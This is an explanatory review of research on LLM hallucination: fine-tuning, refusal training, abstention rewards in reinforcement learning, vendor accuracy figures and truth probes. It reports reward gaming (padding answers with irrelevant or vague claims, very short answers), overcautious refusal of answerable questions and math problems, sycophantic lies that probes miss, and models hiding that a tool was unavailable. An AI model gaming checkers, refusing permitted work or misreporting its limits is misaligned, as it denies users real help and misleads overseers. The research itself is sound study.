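One explanation is that the model picks up a habit of guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's answers came to an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. When a model can't learn an example individually, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. For open questions, the answer is usually a specific name or date, stated with confidence.

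This explains what a model does with questions it could never answer, but Gekhman and colleagues also found that it began to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning new facts makes a model less accurate on similar old ones. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, which countries thousands of made-up places were in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. After 10,000 such facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 percentage points with the blended names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the names and at most 4 with the codes. If the cause were a habit of guessing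 or a shortage of storage space, the names and the codes should have done equal damage.

Their explanation is that the model looks up a place by the vector that represents it, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the output for places with similar vectors:

*push towards "Greece" for Milan ≈ learning rate × size of the correction × overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan*

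The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of names, part blend and part code. The more the vectors for a kind of name overlapped with those of real cities before training, the more the model forgot. The formula predicts this order, though not the exact amounts.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies on ordinary facts, where standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by about 15 points. If the new facts don't matter, developers can train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words. The model then learned to answer in the right format, picked up just 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. If the new facts do matter, developers can add a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the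 model still learned nearly all the new facts. The technique, called self-distillation, dates from 2016, a decade before the explanation for the lost accuracy. That explanation also accounts for why penalizing changes to the weights themselves barely helped. The damage comes from changes in directions that affect the output, and a general penalty on the weights doesn't single those out.

### Training on what the model already knows

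Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, ran into the same problem when they tried to improve biographies by Llama 2 7B. The model's biographies scored 55.4 on FActScore with retrieved documents and 39.1 without them. They fine-tuned the model to write like the better biographies without needing the documents, but its score fell to 35.7, below the 37.9 it got from imitating its own unaided biographies. DPO with retrieval-backed biographies as the better answers and the model's own as the worse ones lowered the score to 23.5 and raised false claims to 35 per biography. When the model wrote both answers in each pair and the one with the higher FActScore counted as better, DPO gave a score of 41.6.

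The retrieval-backed answers plausibly differed from the model's own mainly by including details the model hadn't learned. DPO made answers with such details more likely, and without the documents the model could only make up the details.

FLAME applies this lesson to a general assistant, Llama 2 70B, in two stages. The model first sorts instructions into those that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual instructions, it trains on answers sampled from its own pretrained version instead of answers written by people. The second stage, DPO, adds answer pairs chosen for accuracy to the usual pairs chosen for helpfulness. The resulting model scored 47.9 on biographies, 5.6 points above standard training, and was about as helpful, since a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the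 standard model's 51% of the time. However, the pretrained model had scored 53.1 when shown five example biographies, so FLAME undid only part of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) repeated the first stage on a newer model, Qwen 3 4B, and found no gain. Evidence supported 34% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model's own answers also contain false claims, and training on those may reinforce them. Becker and colleagues propose Recall Rewrite, which starts from the human answers and tests every factual claim in them. Another model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of factual claims passed. The other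 model then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. After training on these answers, evidence supported 56% of the claims in the model's biographies.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also supports training a model on its own text, if that text is filtered. Mistral 7B got 55% of its claims in biographies right after training on text from Wikipedia, and 70% after training on its own biographies with only the claims that Wikipedia supported. Filtering the claims with a probe on the model's activations gave the best result, 77%, although that training text contained more errors. All the training sets had the same number of claims per biography, so length doesn't explain the differences.

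Other recent methods change the training data less. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds a small number of known facts late in training instead of filtering the whole dataset. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that reduce overconfidence by training the model on probabilities spread over several possible next words instead of a single right one.

Preference data needs similar care. In the FLAME experiments, training only for helpfulness increased the false claims per biography from 27 to 35, partly because the answers became longer. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct for this by labeling both answers in each pair as factual or not, and reversing the preference if the preferred answer is less factual. They also add a margin to the DPO loss, which gives more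 weight to pairs where only one answer is factual. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42% to 8%.

The scorer can also lack relevant facts. Kang and colleagues trained models to score biographies, then used the scores in reinforcement learning. They trained one scorer on answers by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts unfamiliar to the scorer, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Another learned to give such claims low scores because it was trained on answers from its own base model, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false. The share of true claims in the resulting biographies was 53% with the first scorer and 64% with the second.

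### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

One can also keep the questions a model can't answer, rather than remove them, and change their answers in the training set. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first ask the model every question in the set. They add "I am sure" to the right answer if the model got it right, and "I am unsure" if it didn't. In another version, they replace the right answer with a phrase like "The answer is unknown" when the model got the question wrong. They then fine-tune the model as usual on the new answers.

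With the second version, LLaMA 13B answered 44% of a set of factual questions and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right. Out of 100 questions, that is 38 right and 6 wrong instead of 67 right and 33 wrong, so the second version avoided about 28 errors but lost about 28 correct answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, both models score about 33. If a wrong answer subtracts three, R-Tuning scores 21 and ordinary fine-tuning scores −34. R-Tuning did better on subjects absent from the training data, where it lost 19 correct answers and avoided 51 errors.

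The model also learned to refuse questions about things that don't exist, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives. With the first version of the labels, it refused 98% of these questions, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test contains no answerable questions, so it doesn't measure needless refusals.

The "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues put them on unfamiliar questions in one training set and on the same number of randomly chosen questions in another. The model trained on the first set said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the second said it about equally often for all questions.

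The examples that aren't refusals matter just as much. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known facts among the factual claims in the other answers. When they asked for biographies of 500 people, the model refused 4 times after training on only unknown facts, 13 times after an even mix and 214 times after only known facts. The share of supported claims was 39%, 40% and 52%, respectively. Apparently, refusal examples do little when the other answers teach the model to state facts it doesn't have, even if only half the facts in those answers are unknown.

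Refusal training can also make a model refuse requests it should fulfill. On a balanced test with invented concepts, Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate from 44% to 66% on unanswerable questions, but also from about 12% to 27% on answerable ones. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

### New knowledge, better recall or fewer claims?

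Fine-tuning for accuracy could add facts, help the model use facts it already has, or get it to claim less. Tian and colleagues tested on people and medical conditions that were not in the fine-tuning data, so whatever the model got right about them came from pretraining, not from facts added by fine-tuning.

Counts of true and false claims help distinguish between the other two possibilities. The table gives averages per biography. The last two rows are calculated from totals that Becker and colleagues published, with each refusal counted as a biography with no claims. The rows use different models, people and checkers, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

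| Change in training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with Wikipedia scores, Llama 2 7B | 13.5 → 19.3 | 6.5 → 2.8 |
| DPO with confidence scores, Llama 2 7B | 13.5 → 11.7 | 6.5 → 3.5 |
| FLAME instead of standard training, Llama 2 70B | 24.6 → 25.9 | 35.0 → 28.5 |
| Recall Rewrite instead of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 3 4B | 10.1 → 5.1 | 18.0 → 4.0 |
| DPO after ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B | 9.3 → 10.5 | 20.9 → 12.4 |

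The first row is the best evidence that fine-tuning can improve the use of existing knowledge, since the model stated more true facts and fewer false ones. Some of the gain may be superficial. In a sample biography of the director Greta Gerwig, the tuned model replaced a false claim about art school with the vague statement that she "started acting at a young age", and it named the same two films twice. FActScore may count both as correct. The model still claimed that Gerwig was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed.

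The confidence-scored model mostly claimed less, which fits a score that rewards sticking to safe topics. Recall Rewrite claimed even less, refusing to write anything about half of the people. Nearly all of its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model made things up. It removed 78% of the unsupported claims but also 49% of the supported ones, which is worthwhile only for readers who can't check the answers.

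Results from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, suggest that the two effects can occur together. During DPO, the number of biographies it refused to write rose from 9 to 200 out of 500, yet it stated more supported facts in total. Alibaba's finished Qwen 3 4B chat model refused about as often as Recall Rewrite and made more than twice as many supported claims, but its training differed in too many ways to show which part was responsible. About 40% of the claims in its biographies still had no support.

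## What happens when training rewards a model for admitting ignorance?

In reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide how much to reward "I don't know." If the reward is no higher than for a wrong answer, the model learns to guess. If it is too high, the model refuses questions it could have answered.

### How the scoring rule changes the lesson

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, a checker gives each one a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

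*advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times, and two answers are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The table compares two scoring rules:

| | Number | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
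|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Withheld | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the two-valued reward, the average is 0.25, so training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly. With the three-valued reward, the average is −0.25, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely.

The difference is greatest for questions the model can't answer. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-valued reward is 0 for all of them. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. The three-valued reward is still higher for the abstentions.

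The three-valued reward favors abstaining only while wrong answers outnumber right ones, the same 50% threshold as in the net score. If the model in the example replaced its four wrong answers with abstentions, the group would have two right answers and six abstentions, for an average reward of 0.25. Abstaining would again be worse than average, so the reward would keep pushing the model towards a right answer if it can find one.

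### Three-valued rewards in practice

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Wei and colleagues who developed the score for long answers) used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The models were then tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's average results as percentages of all questions. The model abstained on the rest.

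| | Right, no documents | Wrong | Net score | Right, with documents | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | −50.3 | 41.1 | 58.9 | −17.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | −13.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | −8.7 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

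When the model had no documents, the three-valued reward barely changed the number of right answers, so nearly all the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. With documents, the model also got 6.7 more questions right out of 100.

The two-valued reward gave the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. With documents, it produced 7.8 more right answers and 28.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the three-valued reward. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

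The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained selectively. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time, while some other methods got nearly all of them wrong. But it still guessed too often on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Both Llama and Qwen had negative net scores on MuSiQue, with and without documents, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

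Training on factual questions can also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" on questions it got wrong, made Llama abstain on 91% of grade-school math problems. Llama trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 3% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%. One likely reason is that R-Tuning never penalizes a needless abstention, whereas GRPO does whenever the model's other answers to the question are mostly right.

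### How much should an abstention be worth?

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a reward of *r*, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents, with the share of right answers calculated from the other two:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
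|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for admitting ignorance from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. Right answers made up 63% of those lost in the second step, roughly the share expected if the model had stopped answering questions it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

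Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they base this on the net score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A developer therefore has to choose the reward based on how the model will be used.

Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they treated the question as one the model couldn't answer and gave abstentions a full point. Adding this rule to the two-valued reward raised the average net score from 4.5 to 11.7, but adding it to the three-valued reward lowered the score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the list of questions the model can't answer goes out of date because the model changes during training.

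The same problem may explain why DPO did poorly here. Its average net score was −10.1 when the pairs of answers were collected once from the original model. Collecting new pairs after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. GRPO, which uses new answers throughout, reached 25.6.

The gains tend to be smaller for larger models. On CRAG, the net score rose by 25.5 points for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and by 10.9 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B's average score across the four sets rose from 22.1 to 29.9, while GPT-5, which is more than a year old, averaged 36.8. How much this reward would improve the best models of late 2026 is unknown.

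### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

Long answers can mix true and false claims, so they need a different rule. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The training prompts are real user requests to OpenAI's models that call for checkable facts. Each prompt comes with up to ten web pages, saved from a Google search before training. During training, Qwen3 8B or 4B writes several answers to each prompt, and a search program picks the eight most relevant passages for each answer. The larger Qwen3 32B then reads the answer and passages together and looks for contradictions. Checking the whole answer at once is two to four times faster than checking every claim separately.

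An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns the same point as a right answer. In the example of eight answers, the two right ones and the two abstentions would all have an advantage of +1, and the four wrong ones −1. A model that always abstained would earn the maximum reward. To prevent this, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

*objective = reward − β × drift*

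Drift is a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single question, the ideal solution to this trade-off is

*new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)*

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the 8B model, so this formula makes wrong answers extremely unlikely. Right answers and abstentions have the same reward, so they keep their original proportions relative to each other. In the example, the model would answer correctly half the time and abstain half the time. If it had given seven right answers, one wrong one and no abstentions, it would always answer correctly. Real training only approximates this, because the model uses the same weights for all questions and training stops early.

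The table compares the results for Qwen3 8B with those of other training methods. In the AlpacaEval test, another language model judges the quality of answers to open-ended requests.

| | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
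| Reward for share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors the most and barely affected the quality of open-ended answers. The average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for the 8B model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for the 4B model. The researchers stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, which limited how far the scores could fall.

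On short questions, the improvement again came mostly from abstaining. The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on two question sets, but these are percentage points, so the relative reductions are larger. On PopQA, which covers facts about people, places and works, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and the trained model abstained on 55.2%. It got 40% of the questions it answered right, up from 22%, so most of its answers were still wrong.

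After training, the model answered fewer questions correctly. Its score across all PopQA questions fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from about 48.8% to 44.2%. When told to make its best guess instead, it did slightly better than the original model on both, so it had not forgotten the answers. Asking for a guess may recover some of the right answers that training taught it to withhold.

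The results for biographies are more encouraging. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Recall Rewrite, the fine-tuning method that removes unknown facts from training answers, cut supported claims by about half. The models and tests differ, but it is evidently possible to reduce false claims without losing many true ones.

### Why not give partial credit?

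A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported can easily raise its score by adding true but irrelevant claims. If 9 of 12 claims are true, adding eight such claims raises the score from 75% to 85% without correcting anything. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way added irrelevant facts or resorted to vague statements, which explains the fall in the AlpacaEval score. Under the binary reward, extra facts can't make up for an error, although it seems less fair to give an answer with 19 true claims and one false one the same score as an entirely wrong answer.

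A binary score is not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also tried giving an answer 1 point if more than half of its claims had support, but the quality of answers still fell. When they replaced the binary score with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker, the model learned to write in the style the checker rated highly. They attribute their reward's success to combining a binary score with a check of the whole answer.

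The binary reward has its own loophole, since a short or vague answer is less likely to contradict anything. In a separate test with β at 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling β prevented this by keeping the model closer to the original. The reward gives no credit for detail, so only this constraint preserves it, and developers have to find the right strength by trial and error.

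### The checker's mistakes become the model's lessons

A checker that is accurate enough to compare two finished models may not be accurate enough to train one, because training reinforces whatever the checker rewards. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule-based one, the resulting model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions. But its net score was −3.6, so it got essentially none right and abstained on the rest. This may be because the rules rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference, so answering almost always lost a point and abstaining was the best policy.

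A checker can also be too lenient. Chen and colleagues' checker tests whether the saved pages contradict an answer, not whether they support it, so an invented detail that the pages don't mention earns full credit. They chose the pages by searching for the reference answer to each request, so the pages are less likely to cover other details the model might invent. This leniency doesn't fully explain the gains, because the final tests on long answers counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved evidence supported it. But training on less well-documented subjects would give the model more room to invent.

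### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

The developer can avoid choosing a value for abstentions by training the model to answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues describe two methods from 2026 that do this, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. RLCR uses the reward

*reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²*

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 30%, its expected reward is 0.09. If it states 90%, the expected reward is −0.27. The best policy is to state the true probability.

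This leaves the decision to the user, who can ignore any answer below a chosen confidence. Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still state falsehoods about things it doesn't know, even if its confidence is accurate. The objection matters most when people read the answer and ignore the number. Software that hides answers below a threshold would avoid the problem if the stated confidence stays accurate on the questions people ask.

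### What OpenAI reports about its deployed models

OpenAI tests its recent models on real conversations in which users reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

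Such a test uses questions that people really asked, but it includes only errors that users noticed, and users are least likely to report the most convincing falsehoods. It may also favor new models. If many of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test consists partly of questions chosen because Sol got them wrong, much as the questions in TruthfulQA were chosen against GPT-3.

Neither measure accounts for how much correct information a response contains, so a model can score better by saying less. OpenAI adjusts its health benchmark scores for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Counting responses with any error favors shorter answers, but the card describes no adjustment for this.

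In an earlier test, from 2025, OpenAI counted the correct and incorrect claims in responses to ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on. GPT-5's reasoning version made far fewer errors than its predecessor, o3, and almost as many correct claims. Of its claims, 4.5% were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3, and it made 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3.

The type of question also matters a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% right and had a hallucination rate of 49%, while the October version got 44% right and had a rate of 52%. If the rate is a share of all questions, the two versions abstained on only about 5% and 4% of them.

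Published figures for 2026 are similarly hard to compare:

- In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
- The 4.2% hallucination rate that OpenAI gave for Astra in September comes with a disclaimer, which Forlini notes, that scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort.
- In the fall, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, reduced the factual error rate on internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7%, as Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports. That is still about one response in six at low reasoning effort.

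These figures suggest that OpenAI's models have become considerably more accurate within each test. They do not mean that Terra makes four times as many errors as Astra in ordinary use, since the reasoning settings differ and the questions may too.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the improvement to training, search or interpretability in the hallucination section of the Astra card. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* comes closest to explaining it, saying that OpenAI brought Astra's advances in factuality to these two models by training them with similar methods. This points to training, but not to a particular reward. The models might know more, reason better, abstain more often or make fewer claims, and the two measures in the card can't distinguish between these possibilities.

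The card does include a test of whether a model admits that it can't do something. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that the tool was unavailable. OpenAI tested both models without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent such deception, so users of those products get the effects of prompting as well as training.

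## What can be read inside a model about the truth of its answers?

Training can make a model more cautious without revealing which of its remaining answers are wrong. People usually find these errors by checking each answer against a source. Detecting them from the model's activations would take much less work, because the model computes its activations anyway.

### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe starts from statements that researchers already know to be true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," half of them true. They had Llama 3.1 8B read each one and recorded the residual stream at the final period, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. This gives a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers for each statement at each of the model's 32 layers. For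 each layer, they subtracted the average vector *μ* and used 70% of the statements to fit the weights *w* in

*probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ))*

The dot means to multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it. The other 30% of the statements were the test set, and the AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards.

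A probe trained on sentences about cities may have learned something specific to cities, so testing it on more of them is a weak test. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) therefore collected statements on six topics and tested their probe on topics missing from its training data. They applied the probe, a small neural network, both to statements the model read and to statements it wrote. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activations can separate true statements from false ones, and that the same weights also work on new topics and sentence structures.

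Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and looked for a direction that gives the pair consistent probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimizes

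*loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second prevents the easy solution of giving 50% to both. A pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair scored 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

Swapping *p⁺* and *p⁻* does not change the loss, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". The loss is also low for any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent such difference, the wording of the two answers, but the next most prominent may not be the model's knowledge. It could be, for example, what a person quoted in the prompt believes.

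### Why a probe can pass one test and fail the next

A probe can reach a near-perfect AUROC by detecting some difference between the statements other than truth. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing "not". Poulis and colleagues saw the same problem with their city probe. At layers 4 to 10 its AUROC was close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia," so it ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result.

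In response to such failures, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that models have two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the relative importance of the two depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Probes trained on sentences about cities worked well on sentences with "not" when they used the middle layers, so the original failure was partly due to probing too early a layer.

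Choosing a better layer doesn't fix every weak result. Another test sentence was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sentences like this had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on the same kind of sentence with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also changed the activations so much that the new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer the questions, so some weak results, especially on multi-step arithmetic, may occur because the model can't do the sums.

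Probes also struggle with some kinds of dishonesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The researchers then asked the model science questions twice, the second time after a supposed expert had given a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. The probes detected these lies barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

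A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove there is no general one. They also suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specialized ones, which is easily possible in vectors with 8,192 entries. A probe that learned such a sum might miss kinds of lies absent from its training data, and they warn that even broadly trained detectors may have this problem.

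Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained version of a model and 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who builds a probe before chat training may therefore need to rebuild it afterwards.

### Can a model encode the right answer and give a wrong one?

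To reduce false outputs, a probe has to judge what the model itself writes. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which word it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", the word that gives the answer. On trivia answers by Mistral 7B, a probe at this key word had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the answer and 0.75 for the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The differences were smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79 in the same order.

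The probes did not generalize well. Orgad and colleagues trained one on each of ten datasets, including trivia, math and film reviews, and tested it on the other nine. Unless the training and test tasks called for similar skills, the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities, which require no training.

Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick the best answer. The largest gains came on questions where Mistral had no preference for the right answer. When it usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one, selecting answers with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that the model's usual choice did not reflect.

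This is the best-known evidence that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one, but "know" in the paper's title may be too strong. The researchers trained the probe on labeled answers, so it might combine clues that the model never combines. They did not change the activations to see whether the model uses this information. The method also works only if the right answer is among the 30 answers.

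Choosing between answers to the same question is easier than judging a single answer. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show why by examining single neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Most neurons carry no useful signal, but a few are consistently more active, or consistently less active, for the right answer than for the wrong ones. Their overall activity also depends on the question, so when the researchers pooled many questions, the values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily and no single cutoff could separate them. Such a neuron can therefore help to choose among options but can't show that a lone answer is false. The researchers also found no apparent connection to truth in the words most closely associated with the best neurons.

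Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compare options in a similar way using a direction in the residual stream. The direction is the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over 50 labeled questions, and the method picks the option furthest along it. This raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy, compared with zero-shot scoring of the same options, from 45% to 84% on TruthfulQA and from 58% to 93% on ARC, a set of science questions. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence because simple rules that ignore the question do almost as well on the original multiple-choice version. The ARC gain is more persuasive, although the method slightly lowered the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

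Armstrong and colleagues also translated the direction from one model to another without using labels from the second. The translated direction gave 88% to 98% of the improvement that the second model's own direction gave, so these directions apparently detect something that isn't specific to one model.

### Recognizing a name is not the same as knowing the answer

A model's confident errors, which it repeats when asked again, are much harder to detect from its activations than errors that vary. Orgad and colleagues used activations to predict whether a model would give many different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. When they tried to predict whether it would keep giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

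In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of false answer. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong association between the two. To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

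Llama 3 8B answered 8,787 of 12,293 questions wrongly. In 16% of these errors, called associated errors, the model drew on something it recalled about the subject. Probes of the model's activations at the last word of the prompt distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The model's output probabilities did worse, with 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or false.

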